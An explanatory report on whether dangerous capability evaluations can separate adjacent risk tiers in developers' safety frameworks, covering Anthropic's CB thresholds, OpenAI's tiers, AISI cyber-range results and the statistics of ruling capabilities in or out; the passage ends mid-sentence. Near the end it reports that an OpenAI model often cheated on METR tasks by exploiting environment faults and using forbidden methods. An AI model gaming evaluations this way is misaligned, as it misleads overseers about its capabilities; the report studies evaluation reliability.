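# Whether dangerous capability evaluations can tell adjacent AI risk tiers apart

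## Risk tiers and the tests that sort AI models into them

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not yet reached CB-2, the company's term for the ability to stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, and restricted the model's help with sensitive biology research anyway.

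Anthropic was applying a scheme of risk tiers. A risk tier is a band of dangerous capability for which a developer's safety framework requires a set of safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, checks on who may use it, and protection of its files against theft. A model enters a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold, the level of ability that separates two adjacent tiers, which the framework usually describes in words. A framework is a ladder if it has two or more thresholds in one risk area, each bringing stricter safeguards, and a single trigger if it has only one threshold, with one set of duties above it. To decide which tier a model belongs in, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm or could cause it by itself.

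METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them use one tier or several.

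### The developers' ladders

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company gradually moved away from that scheme. In October 2024 it limited the term ASL to groups of safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time its models reached the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still relied on ASL standards, but a complete rewrite replaced it in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the ASL labels only for safeguards that already exist. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1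 and the higher CB-2.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), but version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has thresholds only for High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the two lower tiers arguably served no purpose, since every decent model was at least Medium and OpenAI released Medium models anyway. It still regrets their removal, because they gave outsiders a scale on which to place a model. Version 2 may itself be replaced soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was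 still using version 2 in September, when it placed its model Astra at Critical for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a step. Its framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its earlier announcement of the framework to introduce Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out both kinds of level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the revision, explains that a Tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a Critical one.

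Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has three tiers. It defines the lower two by uplift, meaning how much the model improves people's performance on a harmful task compared with the resources they would otherwise have.

| Developer and version | Tiers, lowest first | Thresholds for chemical and biological risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to version 2.2 (history) | AI Safety Levels | Significant help to people with basic technical training; substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | The ASL standard that matches the threshold |
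| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CB-1, CB-2 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons; replacing the scarce experts that novel weapons require | ASL-3 protections; protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High, Critical | Meaningful help to novices with known threats; enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or doing the whole technical job without human intervention | Safeguards before release; safeguards already during development |
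| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Critical level, in version 3.0: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Proportionate mitigation at Tracked; the most rigorous mitigation at Critical |
| Meta, as METR quoted it in December 2025 | Moderate, high, critical | Rising uplift towards a threat scenario; at critical, the model would uniquely enable the scenario | At critical, Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

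Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds. The lower one concerns beginners and known weapons, and the upper one concerns novel weapons, though OpenAI's upper threshold is whether the model could enable an expert and Anthropic's is whether it could replace one. Microsoft's four-level framework instead puts meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat in the same tier, high, as meaningful uplift to a moderately skilled person working on a known one. A model that crossed only Anthropic's lower threshold could therefore share a Microsoft tier with one that had gone some way towards the upper threshold. The position of a boundary depends partly on which actors and weapons a developer chooses to worry about.

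### From a threat model to a tier

Mythos 5.1 illustrates the whole route. (Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.) It starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use the AI model to cause a catastrophe and what currently stops them. The threat model for CB-1 is a person or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon but lack the skill. For CB-2, it is a well-funded team that wants a novel weapon but cannot recruit one of the few people in the world who could design it. Anthropic focuses on the long chain of work that either project would involve more than on whether the model answers any single dangerous question, because such projects require knowledge and skill at many points and tend to fail at several of them.

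The company then turns each account into a qualitative threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. How much help is "significant" is open to interpretation. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. According to notes to the policy, the team in the second account might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the world-leading specialists might number in the hundreds.

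Nobody can check these descriptions directly, since that would mean letting people try to build a weapon. Developers instead use proxy tests, which are safe, measurable tasks that require some of the same abilities. For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology design tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a test on screening DNA orders. For CB-2, it used two tasks from the company Dyno Therapeutics. One involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, with results from 57 human participants for comparison, and the other involved predicting the properties of viral proteins. A model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever it knows, so the CB-1 tests and much of the work with human participants used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had no refusal training.

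Anthropic had set a threshold for each CB-1 test, a score it would treat as notable. The threshold was 0.80 on the two long tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The threshold on the virology questions was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. To reach the lowest level of concern on the DNA test, the model had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, and it did so for one.

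A notable score does not settle a model's tier. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1, but it treated the model as having crossed, as it had with earlier models. In another risk area, political influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of the same model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Since October 2024, it has asked for an overall argument about where the model stands instead of a fixed list of tests.

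A threshold could in principle be a number. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on common capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values with one another and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Such a number would also give little information about biology or cyberattacks in particular, which the existing tiers need.

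The evidence for CB-2 relied more on opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 (no better than textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The top of that scale is close to the wording of CB-2. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No specialist has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic also judged that the model had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration about technical matters, and that it made mistakes only someone with real expertise would catch. It concluded from the ratings and these weaknesses that the model fell short of CB-2.

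Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on the company's periodic risk reports and the plans that depend on them. The officer also approves decisions to release particular models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review such determinations, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

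OpenAI's handling of Astra followed a similar course, but faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, meaning it could not show that the model was below that threshold. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI ruled it in, meaning the tests had shown that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

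### Four kinds of evaluation

The tests that feed these decisions fall into four broad kinds, and they differ a good deal in effort.

- Automated question sets, such as the virology questions, measure knowledge and short pieces of reasoning. Once the questions exist, a developer can rerun them on every new version for little more than the computing time.
- Agentic tasks give the model tools and a goal, and measure whether it can carry a long piece of work through to the end. They take more effort to build and to grade; Anthropic developed its two long virology tasks with three outside organisations.
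- Expert red teaming measures how useful the model seems to specialists who try to draw dangerous help out of it. It uses up the time of people who are scarce by definition.
- Controlled uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task. They come closest to measuring uplift itself, and they need recruits, supervision and often weeks of work.

Anthropic counts uplift trials among its "high-effort" investigations and may skip them for a model that does not advance the frontier. Some exercises share features with more than one kind of test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, to test whether such pairs could match leading experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the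 public evidence, notes that the CB-2 decision depended heavily on such human-intensive work. This is difficult for a developer that releases a new model every few months, because the less labour-intensive tests it can repeat often count for less in the decision at the upper boundary.

Whether such evidence can place a model on one side of a boundary depends on the evaluation's resolution, the smallest difference in capability it can reliably detect. Four things can make that placement uncertain: random error in the scores; incomplete elicitation, which means too little effort (in prompts, tools, further training or computing budget) to draw out what the model can do; vaguely worded thresholds; and the distance between a proxy test and real harm. Developers acknowledge some of this difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out a threshold for automated AI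 research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A stronger objection to ladders is that having several tiers in one risk area implies a resolution the tests lack, so a verdict of "CB-1 but not CB-2", or "High but not Critical", is more precise than the evidence can support.

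## What resolving a boundary between two tiers requires

An evaluation resolves a boundary if it can reliably distinguish a model slightly above the boundary from one slightly below it. The smallest difference in capability that it can reliably detect is its resolution, which usually varies along the scale. A set of moderately hard questions may separate two middling models well but fail to separate two very strong ones, since both answer nearly everything correctly. A developer needs to know the resolution near the boundary, and how fine it has to be depends on the conclusion the developer wants to draw.

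### Ruling in, ruling out, ranking and placing

To rule a capability in, a developer has to show that the model can do at least what the threshold describes. A single success can be enough if the task is as hard as the threshold requires and the model did not succeed through luck or memory. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that submitted the correct answer to a security puzzle without reading the file that held it, because the puzzle was in its training data.

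Ruling a capability out is harder, because a failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt or another tool. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a model's performance on a task can always be improved further, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. One remedy is a large margin of safety, which *Safety Cases* (2024) argues a developer must demonstrate when claiming that a model is incapable of harm. The paper applies this even to GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but that later additions might make more dangerous. Failure on a task much easier than the threshold is therefore better evidence of inability than failure on a task exactly as hard as the threshold.

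Ranking two models can be much easier than placing either one in a tier. Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, and the middle of three tiers runs from 40 to 60. Each score has a standard error of 4, meaning that it would typically vary by about 4 points if the test were repeated with fresh questions. An older model scores 42 and its successor scores 56. The 14-point gap is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference (4 × √2, or 5.7), so the successor is almost certainly stronger. But a 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of each score, so the older model could belong in the lowest or middle tier, and its successor in the middle or highest.

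A ranking helps place a model in a tier only if another model's tier is already known, and then only in one direction. If a model has crossed a threshold, any stronger model has crossed it too, but if a model fell short, a stronger one may or may not have crossed.

To place a model between two boundaries, evaluators must show that it meets the lower threshold and falls short of the upper one. If each conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong, the placement may be wrong up to 10% of the time. The two conclusions also tend to need different tests. Claude Mythos 5.1's high score on virology questions counts towards CB-1 but provides little evidence about CB-2, because a model could answer such questions well and still be unable to replace a scarce specialist.

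### Random error and the width of a tier

Suppose that a score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and that its random errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the standard error is s and the model's true level lies at distance d from a boundary, the chance that the score lands on the wrong side is

Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a model exactly on the boundary the chance is 50%. It is 16% when d equals s and 2.3% when d equals 2s. Bringing it down to 5% takes a distance of 1.64s, which is one way to put a number on the resolution of a test at a single boundary.

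Mythos 5.1 cleared Anthropic's threshold on one of its long virology tasks by 0.01. To show with 95% confidence that the model's true average was above the threshold, that result would need a standard error of about 0.006 or less. On the other task, which the model cleared by 0.07, a standard error of about 0.04 would be small enough. OpenAI calls pass marks of this kind "indicative thresholds" in its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

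A model in a tier with two boundaries can be misclassified if its score falls beyond either one. It is most likely to be classified correctly if it sits in the exact middle of the tier, w/2 from each boundary, where w is the tier's width. For a 95% chance of correct classification there, no more than 2.5% of its scores can fall beyond each boundary. This requires w/2 to be at least 1.96s, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, so the tier must be at least about 3.9s wide. A model away from the middle needs a wider tier.

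Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a product is within permitted limits. In an example from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), a motor oil's viscosity must be between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. A sample measures 13.6 with a standard error of 1.8. The reading is within the limits, but the probability that the oil actually conforms is only 66%, because the permitted range is only about two standard errors wide. When the range is four standard errors wide, a reading must fall in the central tenth to give 95% confidence that the product conforms. A rule that OIML cites for verifying measuring instruments requires a range at least twelve standard errors wide.

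Few models will sit in the middle of a tier. If models are spread evenly along the scale and each score has an uncertainty interval of ±u, about 2u/w of the intervals cross a boundary. In the invented test, u is 8 and w is 20, so about 80% of them do. The share of models placed in the wrong tier is only about 0.8s/w, or 16%. The score therefore puts most models in the right tier, but the developer usually cannot show that it does. Adding a boundary in the middle of the tier would halve w, and every interval would then cross a boundary.

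School examinations can also sort people into adjacent bands. Rudner (2005), in *Expected Classification Accuracy*, calculated how well a ten-question reading test in Maryland would sort pupils into five bands. He expected it to place 81.4% of them correctly, with nearly all the errors putting a pupil in a neighbouring band. Halving the standard error would raise the figure to 91%, and quartering it would raise it to 95%. Because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving it would take roughly four times as many questions of the same quality, and quartering it roughly sixteen times as many.

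The Maryland test was also much less precise at the top of the scale. Its standard error was 11 points at the lowest of the four dividing lines and 57 at the highest. Only about half of the few pupils who truly belonged in the second-highest band would score in that band. The testing agency decided that individual results were not accurate enough and reported only group results. An AI developer can't do the same, because it has to place a single model in a tier.

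Adding questions pitched at the dividing line reduces misclassification. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, simulated a 50-question test with a reliability of 0.92, high by the standards of school testing, and found that it would still put 11.5% of people on the wrong side of a single pass mark. Ten extra questions that were most informative at the pass mark cut that to 8.3%. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend that dangerous capability evaluations test both at the critical level and within some margin of it, with enough overlap between tests that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine the outcome.

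### Bias

Bias is an error that pushes every score the same way. The scores of dangerous capability evaluations are more likely to be too low than too high, for instance because testers did not draw out everything the model could do. Suppose they are too low by an average of b points. A model whose true level is d points above a boundary then scores below it with probability Φ((b − d)/s). If b is larger than d, this probability is more than half, and running more trials pushes it towards 100% because more trials reduce s but not b.

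The table uses the invented test again, with boundaries at 40 and 60, and gives the chance of placing a model in the wrong tier. The last column assumes four times as many trials as the others.

| True level | Correct tier | No bias, s = 4 | 6 points too low, s = 4 | 6 points too low, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Middle | 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 56 | Middle | 16% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 62 | Highest | 31% | 84% | 98% |
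| 64 | Highest | 16% | 69% | 84% |
| 68 | Highest | 2% | 31% | 16% |

With bias, nearly all errors put a model in too low a tier. A model at 56 almost never causes a false alarm, while a model at 62 usually doesn't receive the highest tier's safeguards. Extra trials help with a model at 68, because its average score of 62 is still on the correct side of the line. A model at 62 or 64 has an average score on the wrong side, so extra trials make the wrong answer look better supported.

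A bias that two models share cancels out when a developer ranks them. The developer could therefore accurately measure progress from each model to the next while underestimating every model's capabilities.

If the developer knew the size of the bias, it could add it back to the score. The formulas in OIML's guide assume that whoever made the measurement has already corrected for all significant errors of this kind. If the size is unknown, the developer can instead use a safety margin and act at a score below the boundary. OIML calls this a "guard band" and notes that it reduces one kind of wrong decision but increases the other.

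### A model of how tests miss a crossing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which gaps in the tests make an AI system look less dangerous than it is. The model places all tests on a single scale of danger. A system fails every test above its true level, t. Tests at a level y below t detect what the system can do at a rate r(y), which is higher when evaluators have more good tests for that level.

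The estimate of danger is the level of the hardest test the system passes. Since the model allows no false positives, the estimate can never exceed the truth, and so it gives a lower bound. The chance that it comes out no higher than some level y is the chance that every test between y and t missed:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to t

If the detection rate is a constant k, the estimate settles at about 1/k below the true level. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but it is negative by their formula. The chance of having missed a crossing is exp(−k × distance past the threshold). A system usually has to go some way past a boundary before anyone notices, and how far depends only on the tests above the boundary.

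Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and a strong set of tests has four times the detection rate of a weak one. If the rates are the same at every level of danger, the weak set has slightly less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. They then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, so both rates drop to 0.1 above level 6. The weak set now misses the crossing 40% of the time and the strong set about 10%. When they move the threshold above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

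A ladder of tiers could include both of those thresholds. The strong set would catch about nine crossings in ten at the lower boundary and fewer than two in ten at the upper, so tests that work well at one boundary may not work at the next. Each boundary needs its own tests just above it. Bova and colleagues expect competition between developers to make this worse by leaving less time and money for new tests, especially those for the most severe dangers.

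Bova and colleagues advise splitting the testing budget between levels just above a boundary and levels near the current estimate of danger. Evaluators who tested only just above the boundary would see little of a system's approach and might be unprepared when it crossed. If they tested only near the current estimate, their underestimates would build up over time. Shah and colleagues give a practical reason to test below the boundary as well. Developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they set an earlier pass mark that leaves time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

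The theory covers ruling in much better than ruling out. Bova and colleagues leave to future work an equivalent estimate of what a system cannot do, and they make the strong assumption that tests never give false positives. In Rudner's simulation, 15.8% of the people who belonged below the pass mark passed anyway. If they had three independent attempts and needed only one pass, about 40% would pass. Taking the best of many noisy results can therefore overstate ability. Bova and colleagues also considered fitting their model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, but concluded that detection rates were too hard to infer from them. The model can guide where to put tests, but it doesn't estimate how often real tests miss a capability.

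### Capability on a single scale

All of this treats capability as a single quantity and the boundary as a point on its scale. OIML's procedures apply only to items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value. Rudner doubted that even school algebra meets this condition, since it is a collection of skills and "not truly unidimensional".

Dangerous capability is less likely than algebra to fit on a single scale. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of answers, each in its own units. It argues that adding the three scores would be meaningless and that none of them determines the others. Resistance to requests reflects safeguards more than capability, but capability itself presents the same difficulty. One model may know more biology while another is better at completing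 long projects. Which of them is more dangerous depends on the threat model, and if the answer changes from one threat model to another, the two have no overall ranking.

The upper boundary of a ladder may also describe a different kind of ability from the lower one. A model could keep getting better at the familiar threats behind OpenAI's High threshold without getting much closer to the new ones behind Critical. In that case, no single test could measure the width of the tier between them in points. The written definitions also don't always fix where the line falls. Gekker and colleagues ask for thresholds clear enough that experts would agree whether a result exceeds them, and they want evaluation designers to settle any disputes during the design stage. The formulas apply most directly to a single test with a fixed pass mark, where a developer can at least measure s.

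## Random error in evaluation scores

If a model completes a task on 20% of attempts, it will fail every attempt in about one in six tests of eight attempts each. Random error like this remains even in a test with no bias, and it matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks an ability.

### Ruling out an ability after repeated failure

To rule an ability out, a developer first chooses a success rate, p₀, low enough to count as inability, then tests the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is p₀ or higher. The test is one-sided because only a surprisingly small number of successes counts against the hypothesis. If the attempts are independent, a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ fails all n of them with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5% and the model fails every attempt, the developer can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

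The same calculation run backwards gives the highest success rate that n straight failures leave open:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), a paper on statistical monitoring, generalizes this formula to any confidence level. With a few dozen attempts or more, the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still open (95% bound) | Rule of three |
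|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The right value of p₀ depends partly on how many times a malicious user could try. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter more for cyberattacks, which may be easy to retry, than for a weapons project that would have to stop after a few failures. Neither Anthropic's thresholds nor OpenAI's include a success rate, so whoever designs the test has to choose one.

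In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this into a general procedure for negative findings. They derive exact tests for small samples, including tests that allow for a few successes, and calculate how likely each test is to confirm a real absence. Applying these tools to published data, they find that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that they rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them, although the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

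Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential procedure, which checks the results as they come in. When the capability is absent, it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. The procedure builds on a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which keeps a running total of the evidence.

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the ability absent at the higher rate, and a 20% chance of failing to declare it absent at the lower one. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 473 attempts. Wald's sequential test keeps a running total, to which each failure adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, and from which each success subtracts ln(10), or about 2.3. The developer can declare the ability absent when the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.77, which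 takes 307 failures if there are no successes. If a success occurs in roughly the first 80 attempts, the test ends and the developer can't declare the ability absent. A later success cancels out about 254 failures.

Testing for many capabilities increases the chance of at least one false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this, Bonferroni's and Simes's. Bonferroni's, the simpler one, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of capabilities. A developer making separate claims about ten capabilities would need 528 attempts at each with no successes, instead of 299, to exclude a 1% success rate.

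### Comparing two models and bounding one

A developer may also want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance that each of eight published sets of test prompts would detect a halving of a model's rate of harmful outputs, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for a set of 2,100. Reaching 80%, a common standard in research, would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models.

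Showing that one model gives harmful outputs less than 1% of the time takes far fewer prompts than detecting the halving. It requires 299 responses with none harmful, and seven of the eight sets have enough prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, would have only a 22.6% chance of detecting the halving, but if a model gave no harmful answers to any of the 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the model's rate would be 0.57%.

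Rarer harms take far more prompts to detect. If a model's true rate of harmful outputs were 0.1%, it would have a 59.4% chance of producing none on all of AdvBench. Kaur calls this false certification. Keeping its probability below 5% at that rate takes about 3,000 prompts.

These percentages measure how often a model produces harmful outputs, which depends heavily on its safeguards, so they do not measure its underlying capability. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests may be fully able to carry out all of them. Kaur also assumed the 1% rate, since developers publish few real ones, and compared sets with different purposes. The smallest set measures whether a model refuses harmless requests too often, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, but their success rates are often well above 1%, and large differences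 between high rates take fewer trials to detect.

### An attack completed in 3 attempts out of 10

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model finished it three times, which no model had done before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in six out of ten attempts.

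Chance could easily produce this apparent doubling. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, the probability of a split at least as uneven as AISI's would be about 0.37 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

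Results on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. However, a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time.

One genuine completion in April was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out this attack, so the comparison between checkpoints hardly matters for ruling the capability in. Such a result is a lower bound on what a system can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders, so neither this result nor more completions of the same simulation could show whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

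Comparing models from different developers is no easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate simulation in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Today, a technology news outlet, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later report. On AISI's hardest short security challenges, Digital Today reported average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 therefore scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the short challenges but no higher on the long simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found the two models' capabilities to be similar, and these results don't support a much stronger conclusion.

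AISI gets more information from each attempt by counting completed steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A step count can distinguish two models that both fail to finish, but it is a poor measure of how far a model is from a boundary if the last few steps are much harder than the rest.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

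All the formulas so far assume independent attempts. Ten attempts at AISI's simulation may be close to independent for estimating how often the model completes that simulation. They are much weaker evidence about network attacks in general, because an unusual strength or weakness at the simulation's hardest step would affect all ten attempts.

METR's tests of software ability, which run each model six times on each task, show how strong this effect can be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

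A standard correction for this is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied, ρ would be about 0.67 and the design effect for six attempts about 4.3. Six attempts at each of 20 tasks would make 120 runs, but they would tell METR about as much as single attempts at 28 different tasks. With unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks, the effective sample size would never exceed 30.

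Question sets have the same problem when many of the questions are variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The correction is approximate, especially for rare events, but correlation always makes an unbroken run of failures more likely, which weakens the case for ruling something out.

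It can also be unclear from the reported numbers what the evaluators counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Its figures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. They don't give the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

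Expert red teaming raises a similar question about what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that when a specialist sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last answer, the whole campaign should count as a single trial. A second independent trial would need a fresh start with a different person or random seed.

There may be few independent observations near the top of a scale. For example, the cyber tasks that AISI uses to track trends include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, the model could still fail up to 39% of such tasks, by the same formula that applies to straight failures. AISI calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the attempts, which partly accounts for the small number of tasks, and the upper ends of its intervals for the strongest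 models are very wide. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as "a precise measure of AI capability".

### METR's time horizons

METR summarises each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

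The intervals around these estimates have been wide for some time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, a difference of 2.7 doublings. AISI estimated from METR's results that time horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months, though it used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. At that pace, the interval covers about 11 months of progress, long enough for a developer to release several models.

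METR can rank models more precisely than these intervals suggest, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks and the errors they share partly cancel out. But if a framework set a threshold at, say, 20 hours, the result for Mythos Preview could not show whether the model was above or below it.

The width of an interval in hours is also an uneven measure of differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out data better. METR's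 choice of curve is thus a source of error that more runs would not reduce.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, was harder still to measure, because it often cheated. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task instructions ruled out, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR (2026) reported three ways of scoring the results:

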